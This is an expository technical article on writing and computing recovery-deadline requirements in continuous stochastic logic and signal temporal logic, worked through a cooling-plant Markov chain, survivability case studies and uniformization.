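# Recovery deadlines in continuous stochastic logic and signal temporal logic

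## What a recovery deadline requires

A recovery deadline is the longest time a system may take to return to safe operation after leaving it. Engineers need such deadlines when they cannot guarantee that a machine will always stay within its safe range. For example, a self-driving car should always stay between the lane markings, but a gust of wind or a crowding vehicle can push even a well-built car over the line. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) begin with this problem in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (cyber-physical systems are machines in which software steers a physical process). They require the car to return to its lane quickly, which they call recoverability, and then to stay there for a good while, which they call durability.

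A full recovery requirement has five parts. The trigger is the event that starts the clock, such as a wheel of the car crossing the lane marking. The condition to regain is what must hold again, such as all four wheels being inside the lane. The recovery deadline, α, is how long the car has to regain that condition, and the holding time, β, is how long the condition must then last. The fifth part is the probability that the car meets both time requirements. A manufacturer might require this after at least 99% of departures rather than all of them, because a patch of ice is always possible.

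Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* gives an example from electronics that has every part except the probability. When a trigger switches on, a signal x must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units (α) and stay there for at least 300 (β). The trigger and the condition to regain need separate statements because x may have been acceptable when the trigger switched on. The example also requires the absolute value of x to stay below 6 at all times, with no grace period. A recovery deadline by itself does not restrict how far a system strays before it returns. The same α applies to a car ten centimetres over the line and a car in the oncoming lane, so designers have to add a hard outer limit where distance matters.

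Temporal logic, the family of formal languages for statements about order and timing, has two simpler rules, "always safe" and "eventually safe", but neither tests whether a system recovers promptly and stays recovered. A car breaks "always safe" the first time it leaves its lane, whether it drifts over the line for half a second or ends up in a ditch. It satisfies "eventually safe" even if it returns after an hour and stays only an instant. Putting a time limit on "eventually" rules out late returns but not brief ones. Suppose the rule is that whenever the car is outside its lane, it returns within four seconds. A car that weaves for the whole journey, three seconds out and half a second in, obeys that rule. Chen and colleagues examine these templates, find each inadequate, and combine a deadline and a holding time in a single formula that applies to the first return.

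### A cooling plant as a random model

Cooling plants for large buildings and data centres are a realistic setting for such a requirement, because learned controllers already run some of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests at two commercial sites, where a controller trained by trial and error used 9% and 13% less energy than the manufacturer's rules. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports a saving of 14–21% in a production data centre. At the two commercial sites, the learned controller kept to the comfort limits at about the same rate as the one it replaced, but that rate does not measure how long each lapse lasted.

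In this example, which uses invented figures, a plant of this sort is always in one of three states. In S, the temperature is in range. In D, it is out of range and the AI controller is correcting it. In H, it is still out of range, the controller has stopped trying to correct it, and the plant is waiting for a technician.

| Jump | Rate per minute | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| S to D | 0.02 | a disturbance takes the temperature out of range |
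| D to S | 0.5 | the controller brings it back |
| D to H | 0.1 | the controller fails and calls a technician |
| H to S | 0.05 | the technician restores the plant |

These states and rates make up a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC), a random model that jumps between states after exponentially distributed waiting times. A state's exit rate E is the sum of the rates of all jumps out of it. The chance of leaving the state within t minutes is 1 − e^(−E·t), and the average wait is 1/E minutes. The only jump out of S has rate 0.02, so the plant stays in range for 50 minutes on average, and the chance that it leaves within the next ten minutes is 1 − e^(−0.2), about 18%. Two jumps lead out of D, and whichever comes first decides the next state. Their rates add up to 0.6, so the average stay is 100 seconds. The controller succeeds with probability 0.5/0.6, or five times in six. The remaining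 excursions end in H, where the average wait is 20 minutes.

Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the plant's chance of leaving a state in the next minute is the same however long it has been there. This is often reasonable for sudden disturbances and breakdowns, and the lecture slides *Advanced model checking* call the distribution adequate for many real-life phenomena. It fits the technician less well. Someone who set out 19 minutes ago is presumably nearer than someone who has just left, but in the model both are still 20 minutes away on average. A modeller can reduce this mismatch by splitting H into several consecutive stages, which makes the chain larger.

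Labels connect the chain to the requirement by naming the basic facts that are true in each state. Here S has the label "safe", and D and H do not. Since formulas use only labels, the same formula can apply to a chain with three states or three million. The chain represents the AI controller only through its effect on the transition rates, without modeling the neural network inside it. A better controller would have a higher rate from D to S or a lower rate from D to H.

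The plant's owner sets α at 10 minutes and β at 30. The trigger is the jump from S to D, and the condition to regain is "safe". The clock keeps running when the controller hands over to the technician, because the plant is still out of range. This makes H the weak point, since its average wait is twice the deadline. The owner also chooses the required probability, and a sensible choice depends on what a plant with these rates can achieve.

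The chance that this plant stays in range for a whole eight-hour shift is e^(−9.6), about 7 in 100,000, so nearly every shift would fail an "always safe" requirement. A long-run average is no substitute, because it doesn't limit how long an excursion lasts. The plant is in range 91% of the time, and its excursions last five minutes on average. If all four rates were divided by 100, the plant would still be in range 91% of the time, but its average excursion would last more than eight hours.

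### The same plant as a signal

The plant's behaviour can also be recorded as a signal, which is a measured or simulated quantity as a function of time. Maler and Ničković let one signal combine several real-valued quantities with several true-or-false ones. For the plant, these might be the temperature and a flag that is true while a technician is on the way. Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues note in *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* that requirements for such systems typically concern the signals of sensors and actuators. A comparison such as "the temperature is at most 27 °C" is true or false at each moment, so it can be used much as the labels are. The signal also contains detail that the chain omits, such as whether the temperature was a tenth of a degree too high or ten degrees.

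Sensors take readings at intervals, and the value is usually treated as constant until the next reading. A trace is the finite record of one run. Chen and colleagues, for instance, tested their formulas on a simulated delivery drone with 20 readings a second over 130 seconds. If the cooling plant took a reading every five minutes, about 68% of the excursions that the controller corrects by itself would fall between two readings and be missing from the trace. With a reading every minute, about a quarter would. The trace must also be long enough, because one that stops 20 minutes after the return cannot show whether the plant stayed in range for 30.

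A CTMC suits questions about all the random futures that may follow a departure, such as the probability that the plant will be back in range within ten minutes. The answer covers runs that nobody has observed, and it is as accurate as the rates. A signal suits questions about one physical trajectory, such as whether the plant recovered in time last Tuesday afternoon. Answering them doesn't require knowing any rates or how the controller works. Maler and Ničković treat the system as a black box and check its behaviours one at a time. They acknowledge that this is incomplete, since it can catch faults but doesn't guarantee that the system is correct.

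Because of this difference, the fifth part of the requirement, the 95% probability, fits naturally in a formula about a CTMC but not in one about a single trace. A trace either meets the deadline or misses it, and one miss does not contradict a 95% requirement. Analysts can estimate the probability from many traces, but the percentage then comes from the statistics, not from the verdict on any one trace.

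### Where the two logics came from

Continuous stochastic logic (CSL) is the older of the two languages. Aziz, Sanwal and colleagues introduced it in 1996, in *Verifying Continuous Time Markov Chains*, to state bounds on the probability of timed events in a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC). In their worked example, a four-state chain should pass from output a to output b within 4 seconds with a probability above 0.03. The true probability is below 1/45, about 0.022, so the chain fails. The example has a deadline and a probability but no holding time. Their main result was a proof, based on theorems about transcendental numbers, that a procedure can settle every question of this form. Zhang, Jansen and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient CSL Model Checking Using Stratification*, call the procedure impractical, report that it gives wrong answers on some chains, and correct it.

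Baier and colleagues made the logic usable in a series of papers between 1999 and 2003. The last, *Model-checking algorithms for continuous-time Markov chains* (2003), reduces the timed question to calculating how likely the chain is to be in each state at a given moment, for which engineers already had efficient numerical methods. General-purpose programs now do these calculations, and *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) lists PRISM and Storm among the mature ones.

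Signal temporal logic (STL) grew out of a different practical problem, that of checking analog circuit designs by simulation. Simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex circuit's behaviour can take hours or days, and somebody then has to decide whether the resulting curves are acceptable. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), Maler and Ničković took a logic for timed true-or-false events, added a translation from continuous values into such events, and generated checking programs automatically from the formulas. The circuit example with its 600 and 300 time units shows that STL could express recovery and holding early on, but a way to treat them as a pair came later. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) points out that an earlier measure, which some researchers had equated with resilience, could quantify how fast a system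 recovered but not how long the recovery lasted. Chen and colleagues combined recovery and holding in one formula, with α and β as parameters, and scored the two separately.

### Recovery requirements in guaranteed-safe AI

Formulas of this kind also have a place in proposals for AI with proven safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a mathematical model of how the AI system affects its surroundings (the world model), a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification relative to the model. For the cooling plant, the CTMC would be the world model, the recovery requirement the specification, and a program such as PRISM the verifier. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. In an example from the same paper, if the model is wrong with probability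 at most ε per step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one-minute steps, an ε of 0.001 and the 40 minutes of α and β together, that lower bound is 96%. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, because errors in observation, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. One commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online defence of the approach, found it "risible" to expect that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. A temperature range and two lengths of time are easy to specify, so for the plant that doubt applies mostly to the rates. The British research agency ARIA funds work on such guarantees, and its programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann), still foresees specifications in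 probabilistic temporal logic and lists Markov processes among the models. But ARIA has moved its demonstrations towards cybersecurity, and its *Safeguarded AI* page announces that a planned second call for cyber-physical applications will not go ahead, though the first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end.

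## Writing a recovery deadline in continuous stochastic logic

CSL builds two kinds of formula from the labels on a chain's states. A state formula is true or false of a state, such as D in the cooling plant. A path formula is true or false of a path, which is one complete random run of the chain, including the time of every jump. "The plant is back in range within ten minutes" is a path formula, because it is true of some runs from D and false of others. Putting a bound on the probability of the runs that satisfy it gives a state formula, which is true or false of D.

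### State formulas, path formulas and until

The grammar has only a few forms, which Calder and Sevegnani (2016) set out in *Stochastic model checking for predicting component failures and service availability*. In the table, Φ and Ψ stand for any state formulas and φ for any path formula. The examples assume that state D of the plant has its own label, "correcting".

| State formula | True in a state when | In the cooling plant |
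|---|---|---|
| a label | the state has that label | safe is true in S |
| ¬Φ | Φ is false there | ¬safe is true in D and H |
| Φ ∧ Ψ | both are true there | ¬safe ∧ ¬correcting is true in H |
| P≥p [φ] | the paths from that state that satisfy φ have a total probability of at least p | P≥0.8 [X safe] is true in D |
| S≥p [Φ] | the long-run probability of being in a state where Φ is true is at least p | S≥0.9 [safe] is true in all three |

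The constant "true" is also a state formula, and >, ≤ or < can replace ≥. P is the probability operator, and S is the steady-state operator, which is unrelated to the plant's state S. The X in the fourth row means "in the next state". From D, the plant's next state is S with probability 5/6, which satisfies a lower bound of 0.8.

Recovery deadlines use the other path formula, time-bounded until, written Φ U^I Ψ, where I is a time interval such as [0, 10]. A path satisfies it exactly when Ψ is true at some time t in I and Φ is true at every earlier time, starting from 0. Φ need not be true at t itself. A path on which Φ always holds but Ψ is never true during I does not satisfy the formula. If I includes 0 and Ψ is true at time 0, the path satisfies the formula regardless of what happens later.

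For a plain recovery deadline, the interval should start at zero, because a lower limit above zero makes the formula false on paths that recover before that limit and stay safe. For example, ¬safe U^[5,10] safe is false on a path that returns to range after three minutes and stays there, because the path would have to remain unsafe until at least minute five.

### The plant's requirement in symbols

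For state D and the owner's ten-minute deadline, the formula is

P≥p [ ¬safe U^[0,10] safe ]

The formula means that, with probability at least p (P≥p), the plant is not safe (¬safe) until (U), at some time from 0 to 10 minutes from now ([0,10]), it is safe. "Now" is the moment when the chain is in the state under test. Suppose the plant enters D at time 0, the controller gives up at minute 2, and the technician finishes at minute 9. That path satisfies the until formula with t = 9. If the technician finishes at minute 12 instead, the path does not satisfy it, whatever happens afterwards.

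The left-hand side, ¬safe, is redundant in this formula. The plant is unsafe by definition before its first return, so "unsafe until safe" means the same as "true until safe", which many authors abbreviate to F^[0,10] safe ("F" for "future"). The left-hand side matters when it restricts how the plant may get back. If it is "correcting" instead, the formula covers only the excursions that the AI controller ends by itself, and its probability from D cannot exceed five in six even with no deadline. If the plant had an additional label for dangerous overheating, the left-hand side could be "not overheating", which would add the hard outer limit that a deadline alone lacks.

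The formula now includes four of the five parts of a recovery requirement. The trigger is the choice of D as the starting state, the condition to regain is on the right of the until, α is the upper end of the interval, and the required probability is the bound on P. Adding the fifth part, the holding time, requires a second probability formula inside the first. An owner who has not yet chosen p can use the PRISM query P=? [ ¬safe U^[0,10] safe ] to get the probability itself, which PRISM computes by following the chain's state probabilities forward in time.

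### After any disaster

Most systems have more than one way to be in trouble, and a requirement usually has to cover all of them. Since a CSL formula is true or false of a single state, "after any disaster" becomes an implication that must be true in every state of the model:

disaster ⇒ P≥p [ true U^[0,T] recovered ]

Φ ⇒ Ψ is shorthand for ¬(Φ ∧ ¬Ψ), so states without the "disaster" label satisfy the implication automatically. Each state with the label must meet the probability bound on its own, so the result depends on the lowest recovery probability among these states, not the average.

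This makes the choice of label important. If the plant's owner writes the implication with ¬safe on the left, it applies to H as well as D. From H, only the technician can bring the plant back into range, and the chance that the technician finishes within ten minutes is 1 − e^(−0.5), about 39%. The formula therefore fails for any p above about 0.39, even though no excursion begins in H. It also allows a plant in H another ten minutes, although the plant has already been out of range for some time. For the requirement as the owner stated it, "correcting" is the right label, since every excursion begins in D. The 39% is the chance of recovery within ten minutes once the controller has given up, which an operator might want to know at that point.

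### Survivability

Cloth and Haverkort (2005), in *Model checking for survivability*, used CSL in this way to define survivability, the ability of a system to recover from a disaster such as an earthquake or a deliberate attack. One of the term's many earlier informal definitions, which Avritzer, Carnevali and colleagues (2015) state in a slightly generalised form in *Survivability Evaluation of Gas, Water and Electricity Infrastructures*, is the ability "to recover predefined service levels in a timely manner after the occurrence of disasters". Avritzer and colleagues concede that this definition gives no method for deciding whether a particular system is survivable. The implication above provides a method once someone specifies the disaster, the service level, the time T and the probability p.

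*Model Checking Algorithms for Markov Reward Models* (Cloth, 2006) turns the definition into a general formula that engineers can fill in for each system. The formula is written in an extension of CSL that also limits an accumulated quantity, so a requirement could cap the energy or money spent during recovery as well as the time.

The formula does not specify whether the model should include the disaster's arrival. Avritzer and colleagues call a model that includes it ROOD (random occurrence of disasters). Such a model has jumps into the disaster states, each with a rate, like the plant's jump from S to D with rate 0.02. They call a model that starts after the damage GOOD (given the occurrence of disaster).

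A given-disaster model needs no estimate of how often disasters happen, which is usually the least reliable number in the analysis. Avritzer and colleagues call the occurrence process and its probabilities "mostly very difficult to establish". In the plant example, the until formula is settled at the first return to S, so nothing that happens afterward can affect the answer. Deleting the 0.02 from the table of rates therefore does not change the probability of returning from D within ten minutes. The repair rates still matter, but repairs are generally more frequent than disasters and better recorded.

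Cloth points out in *Model Checking Survivability* that when the failure is given, a formula can cover only the recovery, while a model with random failures also allows constraints on long-run behaviour. If the plant had no jump out of S, its long-run probability of being in range would be 1, which is useless to the owner. A holding time also requires the disturbance rate, because that rate determines how long the plant stays in range after it returns.

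### The Google file system

Cloth and Haverkort's main example was the Google file system, and Baier and colleagues (2013) later published detailed figures for it. The system cuts files into chunks and keeps three copies of each chunk on different machines, called chunk servers, while a single master server keeps track of where the copies are. The model is a stochastic Petri net, a diagram of conditions and timed events from which a program can generate the much larger CTMC. The disaster is a large-scale failure of the servers. Service level 3 is the strictest target and requires three copies to be available again. The formula is

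disaster ⇒ P≥p [ true U^[0,T] service level 3 ]

With 60 chunk servers, the worst-case probability of recovery depends very strongly on T, measured in the model's time units.

| Deadline T | Worst-case probability of reaching service level 3 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0018 |
| 60 | 0.507 |
| 80 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.99999 |

A requirement of 99% therefore fails at T = 60 and passes at T = 80. The probability rises far more steeply than it would if repair were a single exponential step. An exponential repair time with the same probability of 0.507 at T = 60 would give about 0.38 at T = 40 and only 0.69 at T = 100. Recovery in the file system consists of many steps, and the sum of many random times varies much less, relative to its average, than a single one does. Someone who knew only the average recovery time and assumed an exponential distribution would greatly overestimate the probability of meeting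 short deadlines and greatly underestimate it for long ones.

With fewer than 60 servers, the probability is zero for every T, because the machines do not have enough storage space for the third copies. Extending the deadline therefore cannot help. An engineer who saw a cluster of 59 servers miss repeated deadlines might wrongly conclude that the repairs were too slow.

These figures assume a fixed probability for each type of failure. Baier and colleagues also left the type of failure unspecified, which turns the CTMC into a model with choices (a continuous-time Markov decision process, or CTMDP) and the single result into a range. At T = 60, that range is 0.372 to 0.515. The first model's value of 0.507 meets a 50% requirement, but an engineer who doesn't trust the assumed mix of failures can rely on only 37%.

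### A safety-critical communications service

Calder and Sevegnani applied the same formula to a working system, a communications service on which a large organisation's main safety-critical system depends. They explain in an earlier paper on the service, *Do I need to fix a failed component now*, that the company and the application must stay private. The service covers 35 sectors from 17 sites, and each site has main and backup channels for transmitting and receiving. The sector they analysed has three sites and loses service only when all three are out, which would be catastrophic for the organisation.

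They took most of the rates from one year of the company's fault records, which contained 61 alarms for this sector. The average time between failures was 452 hours and the average repair took 18. The resulting chain has 389,017 states. In one of them everything works, in 222,641 the sector has lost some redundancy but still provides service, and in the remaining 166,375 it provides none. The last group has the label "noservice", and the requirement is

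noservice ⇒ P≥q [ F^[0,t] ¬noservice ]

(The published formula has ≤ q where the explanation around it needs ≥ q. As printed, it would require recovery to be unlikely.)

In one of the disaster states, every transmitter and receiver channel at all three sites is under maintenance. From there, the sector fails a requirement of an 80% chance of recovery within 10 hours but passes one of 90% within 40 hours. From any state without service, it passes a requirement of 90% within 48 hours. Calder and Sevegnani established this using the state with the slowest recovery, in which environmental failures such as floods have knocked out all three sites.

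The study also shows how hard it is to estimate the rate of disasters. The year of records contained no complete site failure, so Calder and Sevegnani had to search earlier years to find one, and they estimated a rate of one in 11.33 years. Their chain, which does include random failures, gives a long-run probability of 10^(−8)% for having no service, or about three thousandths of a second a year. That probability is based partly on a single recorded event, and nobody could check it by observation. The 48-hour result doesn't depend on how often all three sites go down together.

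A given-disaster analysis avoids guessing how often a disaster happens, but its result depends on the repair rates afterwards, which the modeller still has to judge. Calder and Sevegnani's model may be too optimistic about these. They assume that resources are readily available and leave the repair rates at their everyday values, though they note that a user can change them. The sites also behave independently, so the model repairs all three in parallel. A flood that hits all three at once could block the roads to them, or leave one crew to visit them in turn.

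The formula also sets a low service level. A sector with one barely working site counts as recovered, whereas the Google requirement is met only with all three copies. Calder and Sevegnani found a probability of 0.296 that a sector in the worst state with one degraded site and two dead ones would lose all service within 48 hours. A sector could therefore meet its recovery deadline by reaching such a state and lose all service again the next day.

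### A condition on the way back

Neither of these two studies restricts what happens before the recovery. Avritzer and colleagues do so for a sewage treatment works in the Dutch city of Enschede, where a pump at the inlet fails in wet weather. A repair takes two hours on average, with an exponential distribution, and in the meantime the sewers fill up. The question is whether the crew can finish before waste water runs into the streets. If f is the time of the failure in hours, the formula is

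(water in the streets < 0.01) U^[f, f+30] (pump repaired)

They call the left-hand side the safety condition and the right-hand side the recovery condition. The interval starts at f because the model's clock starts before the pump breaks, and the streets must stay dry from the beginning of the run. Avritzer and colleagues describe the formula as requiring no overflow for 30 hours or until the repair, whichever comes first, but the until operator also requires the repair to happen within the 30 hours. The difference hardly matters when repairs take two hours on average, because the chance of one taking more than 30 hours is e^(−15), about three in ten million.

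Because water levels vary continuously, describing the works takes a richer model than a CTMC. The formulas are written in a related language called Stochastic Time Logic, which is also abbreviated STL but is not signal temporal logic. The failure time is given, and the analysis is fast enough to repeat for many failure times and rates of inflow. The probability of success is lower when the inflow is higher or the pump fails later. The works can handle an inflow of 5.25 in the model's units, and Avritzer and colleagues tried inflows from 6 to 13. At those rates the sewers are already filling before the failure, so a pump that breaks after five hours leaves the crew less time than one that breaks after half an hour. The 30-hour deadline is the same in both cases, but the crew's time is really limited by the space left in the sewers, which only the safety condition takes into account.

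## Computing the probability of recovering in time

To check P≥p [ ¬safe U^[0,10] safe ] for state D of the cooling plant, a program has to calculate the probability of recovery within ten minutes and compare it with p. Baier and colleagues (2003) define this probability exactly with an equation. They avoid solving the equation by changing the chain slightly and calculating the probability that the changed chain is in a safe state at the deadline.

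### The integral equation

Let F(s, t) be the probability that a run from state s satisfies Φ U^[0,t] Ψ. If Ψ is true in s, the run has already succeeded and F(s, t) = 1. If neither Φ nor Ψ is true in s, the run has already failed and F(s, t) = 0. If Φ is true and Ψ is false, the chain must jump to another state before it can succeed, and

F(s, t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−E(s)·x) · Σ R(s, s′) · F(s′, t − x) dx

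The sum runs over all states s′. R(s, s′) is the rate of the jump from s to s′, E(s) is the exit rate of s, and x is the time of the first jump. e^(−E(s)·x) is the chance that the chain is still in s at time x, R(s, s′) dx is the chance that it jumps to s′ in the next instant, and F(s′, t − x) is the chance of success from s′ in the remaining time. The equation is recursive because F appears on both sides.

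From H, the only jump leads to S, so F(H, t) = 1 − e^(−0.05t). From D, the equation becomes

F(D, t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−0.6x) · [0.5 + 0.1 · F(H, t − x)] dx

For a ten-minute deadline, the probability that the AI controller restores the temperature in time is 0.8313, which comes from the 0.5 term. The probability that the controller gives up and the technician still finishes in time is 0.0564, which comes from the second term. The total probability of recovering in time is 0.8877.

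This was easy because H doesn't lead back to D. In a chain with loops, the values for different states depend on one another, and a program has to approximate all the integrals together. Katoen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues recount in *Faster and Symbolic CTMC Model Checking* that early model-checking algorithms for CSL did this.

### Making states absorbing

Baier and colleagues delete all jumps out of the target states, where Ψ is true, and the forbidden states, where neither Φ nor Ψ is true. This makes each of these states absorbing, meaning that the chain cannot leave it. A run satisfies the formula if it reaches a target state in time and fails if it enters a forbidden state first, whatever it does next. In the changed chain, the run stays in whichever of these states it reaches first, so F(s, t) is the probability that the changed chain is in a target state at time t.

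In the plant, S is the only target state and there are no forbidden ones. Deleting the jump from S to D makes S absorbing. A run from D is then still in D at time t with probability e^(−0.6t), and it is in H with probability (2/11)(e^(−0.05t) − e^(−0.6t)). The probability of not having recovered by time t is the sum:

e^(−0.6t) + (2/11)(e^(−0.05t) − e^(−0.6t))

The probability that the plant has not recovered by ten minutes is 0.0025 + 0.1098, or about 0.112, so the probability of recovery is 0.888. This meets a requirement of 85% but not one of 90%. Nearly all the late runs are waiting for the technician.

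Without the deletion, the calculation would give 0.845 instead of the correct 0.888. The 0.845 is the probability that the original plant is in range at exactly minute ten, which is lower because some runs have recovered and left the range again by then.

Some states become forbidden when the left-hand side is stricter. If it is "correcting" instead of "¬safe", H is forbidden, and the probability includes only the controller's contribution of 0.831.

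If the interval starts after time zero, the calculation has two phases. For Φ U^[a,b] Ψ, Φ must hold throughout the first a minutes, so the first phase makes only the states without Φ absorbing and calculates the probability of being in each state at time a. The second phase starts from the states where Φ holds, with b − a minutes left, and makes the Ψ states absorbing as well. The probability of satisfying the formula is the sum, over these starting states, of the probability of being in the state at time a multiplied by the probability of reaching a Ψ state from it in the second phase.

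For ¬safe U^[5,10] safe from D, the plant is still in D at minute five with probability 0.050 and in H with probability 0.133. The chances of recovery from these states in the next five minutes are 0.818 and 0.221, so the result is 0.070, the proportion of excursions that last between five and ten minutes. Replacing ¬safe by "true", which made no difference for [0, 10], raises the result to 0.880 here, because the plant may then recover before minute five, and a run that is safe at minute five succeeds at once.

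### Uniformization

The remaining task is to find the probability of being in each state at a given time. Few chains have a formula for this as short as the plant's, so programs use uniformization, which replaces the CTMC with a chain that moves in steps and treats the number of steps taken by that time as random.

We first choose one rate q for all states, at least as large as the largest exit rate. For the plant, q = 0.6 is enough. A clock ticks at random times with rate q, and the chain can move only at ticks. At each tick, it goes from s to s′ with probability R(s, s′)/q and stays in s with probability 1 − E(s)/q. The chain therefore tends to remain in a slow state for many ticks, which makes its average stay there correct.

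These probabilities form the step matrix:

| From | to S | to D | to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| H | 1/12 | 0 | 11/12 |

The number of ticks in t minutes follows a Poisson distribution with mean q·t, which is 6 for the ten-minute deadline. The probability of exactly k ticks, called the Poisson weight, is then e^(−6)·6^k/k!. A run from D has not recovered after zero ticks. After k ≥ 1 ticks, it has recovered with probability 1 − (1/6)(11/12)^(k−1). The probability of recovery by the deadline is the sum over k ≥ 1 of this probability times the Poisson weight.

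| Ticks k | Poisson weight | Recovered after k ticks | Sum of products up to k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0149 | 0.8333 | 0.0124 |
| 3 | 0.0892 | 0.8600 | 0.1269 |
| 6 | 0.1606 | 0.8921 | 0.5286 |
| 10 | 0.0413 | 0.9238 | 0.8479 |
| 15 | 0.0009 | 0.9507 | 0.8872 |
| 21 | 0.000001 | 0.9708 | 0.8877 |

The sum approaches 0.888, the value from the formula. The two agree exactly because the infinite sum for the runs that have not recovered simplifies to e^(−6) + (2/11)(e^(−0.5) − e^(−6)), which is the earlier formula at t = 10.

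A program must stop the sum after finitely many terms, but it can calculate a bound on the resulting error in advance. Each omitted product lies between zero and its Poisson weight, so the sum is too low by at most the total omitted weight. Stopping after k = 15 omits a weight of 0.0005, which places the true probability between 0.8872 and 0.8878. For an error below one in a million, the program must continue to k = 21. *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (Nielsen, Nielson and colleagues, 2012) recommends uniformization partly for this bound and partly because no term is negative. A series with large positive and negative terms can lose accuracy when they cancel.

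### Cost and precision

Each tick requires multiplying the step matrix by a list of probabilities, which takes about one multiplication per transition. The number of ticks to consider grows roughly in proportion to q·t, so with M transitions the total work is of order q·t·M. Doubling the deadline or the largest rate therefore roughly doubles the running time.

The original method started from one state at a time, so a chain with N states needed N separate calculations. Katoen and colleagues reduced this to one by working backwards. They begin with a list that has a 1 for every target state and a 0 for every other state. After k multiplications, each state's entry is its probability of reaching the target within k ticks. In the plant, the pass that produces 0.888 for D also produces 0.393 for H. The saving matters most for "after any disaster" requirements. In Calder and Sevegnani's model,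 a single backward pass covers all 166,375 states without service.

The probability is harder to compute when a model has both very fast and very slow rates. Suppose the owner adds the controller's individual adjustments to the plant, ten a second on average. The common rate rises to at least 600 per minute, and the ten-minute deadline now covers about 6,000 ticks instead of six, although the technician is as slow as before. Nearly all the Poisson weight lies between about 5,600 and 6,400 ticks. A program can ignore the weights below that range, but it still has to do the multiplications that lead up to it. The formula for each weight also includes the factor e^(−6000), which is far too small for an ordinary floating-point number. Katoen and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the weights with the Fox–Glynn algorithm, a standard procedure.

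A program can save time by stopping when the probabilities no longer change from tick to tick. This is risky in a model whose rates differ widely. With 1,000 adjustments a second, a plant in H would have a probability of 0.0000008 of recovering at each tick. A program that treated changes below one in a million as zero could report that the plant never leaves H.

Rounding and truncation also leave a gap between calculating the probability and deciding whether it meets the bound. If p lies within the error of the calculated value, the program needs more digits, and it might seem that it could go on forever when the two are exactly equal. For a recovery formula with rational rates, deadline and p, that can't happen except in trivial cases. The plant meets the bound if

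(1 − p) − (9/11)e^(−6) − (2/11)e^(−1/2) ≥ 0

By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, a sum of this kind, with non-zero algebraic coefficients and different algebraic exponents, is never exactly zero. (Algebraic numbers are the roots of polynomials with rational coefficients.) Computing enough digits therefore always determines its sign. This is why CSL is decidable, and *Checking Continuous Stochastic Logic against Quantum Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2022) uses the same fact for a quantum version of these chains. Decidability doesn't automatically extend to other logics. *A Probabilistic Logic for Verifying Continuous-time Markov Chains* (2020) introduces a language whose algorithm must find the exact times at which such sums cross zero, and its proof of decidability assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory when the paper appeared.

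### Current tools and recent results

PRISM uses uniformization to compute the probability of time-bounded until formulas. A user can leave the deadline as an unspecified constant T and evaluate P=? [ F<=T "safe" ] over a range of values to get a curve of recovery probability against deadline. The main changes in version 4.11, released on 9 October 2026, concern rewards, decision processes and file formats.

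Storm is the main alternative. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to describe a model in ordinary Python code, from which a library generates all the reachable states. Its examples are decision processes in discrete time. With CTMCs too, a few lines of code can describe far more states than a computer can store.

Memory is often a tighter limit than running time. PRISM can store the step matrix as a decision diagram, a graph that stores repeated patterns only once, and Katoen and colleagues showed that all the operations needed for CSL can be done on such diagrams. This saves memory when the model is regular, for example when it consists of many identical machines.

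Another approach is to merge similar states. Hu, Taylor and Zhang (2026), in *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds*, group states into blocks and choose each block's rates by averaging the waiting times of its states. Averaging the rates instead would make the merged chain too fast. Their main result bounds the error in the probability of reaching a target by any given deadline, without solving the original chain. They also proved this result in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

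The plant shows why such a bound is necessary. Merging D and H by this rule gives one out-of-range state with a return rate of about 0.085 per minute and a 0.57 probability of recovering within ten minutes. The true probabilities are 0.888 from D and 0.393 from H. Merging works better for states that behave alike, but the exit rates of D and H differ by a factor of twelve. The rule also gives both states equal weight, although every excursion begins in D.

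The effect of errors in the rates is easy to calculate when every rate is off by the same factor. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) compares chains that almost match, and one of its proofs relies on the fact that multiplying every rate by a factor has the same effect as multiplying the deadline by it. If all the plant's rates were really 10% lower, its probability of recovering within ten minutes would be the original model's probability for nine minutes, which is 0.880. If only one rate were wrong, the owner would have to run the calculation again.

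### When waiting times are not exponential

All of this assumes that the waiting time in each state is exponential, but the total recovery time need not be. The plant takes five minutes to recover on average, 1.67 in D and 3.33 in H, though most excursions are much shorter and a few are very long. An analyst who knew only the average might model the recovery as a single exponential repair, or as one that always takes exactly five minutes.

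| Minutes since leaving range | Not yet recovered: plant | Exponential repair, mean 5 | Fixed 5-minute repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 11.2% | 13.5% | 0 |
| 20 | 6.7% | 1.8% | 0 |
| 30 | 4.1% | 0.25% | 0 |

The single exponential slightly overstates the share of unfinished recoveries at ten minutes, but understates it by a factor of sixteen at thirty minutes. For the Google file system, the error at long deadlines was an overstatement.

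The plant model has the same problem because it assumes that the technician's waiting time is exponential. This makes recovery look more likely within ten minutes and less likely within 30. If the technician always took exactly 20 minutes, a plant in H would never recover within ten minutes, and the overall probability of recovering by then would fall from 0.888 to 0.831. But only 0.04% of recoveries would remain unfinished after 30 minutes, instead of 4.1%.

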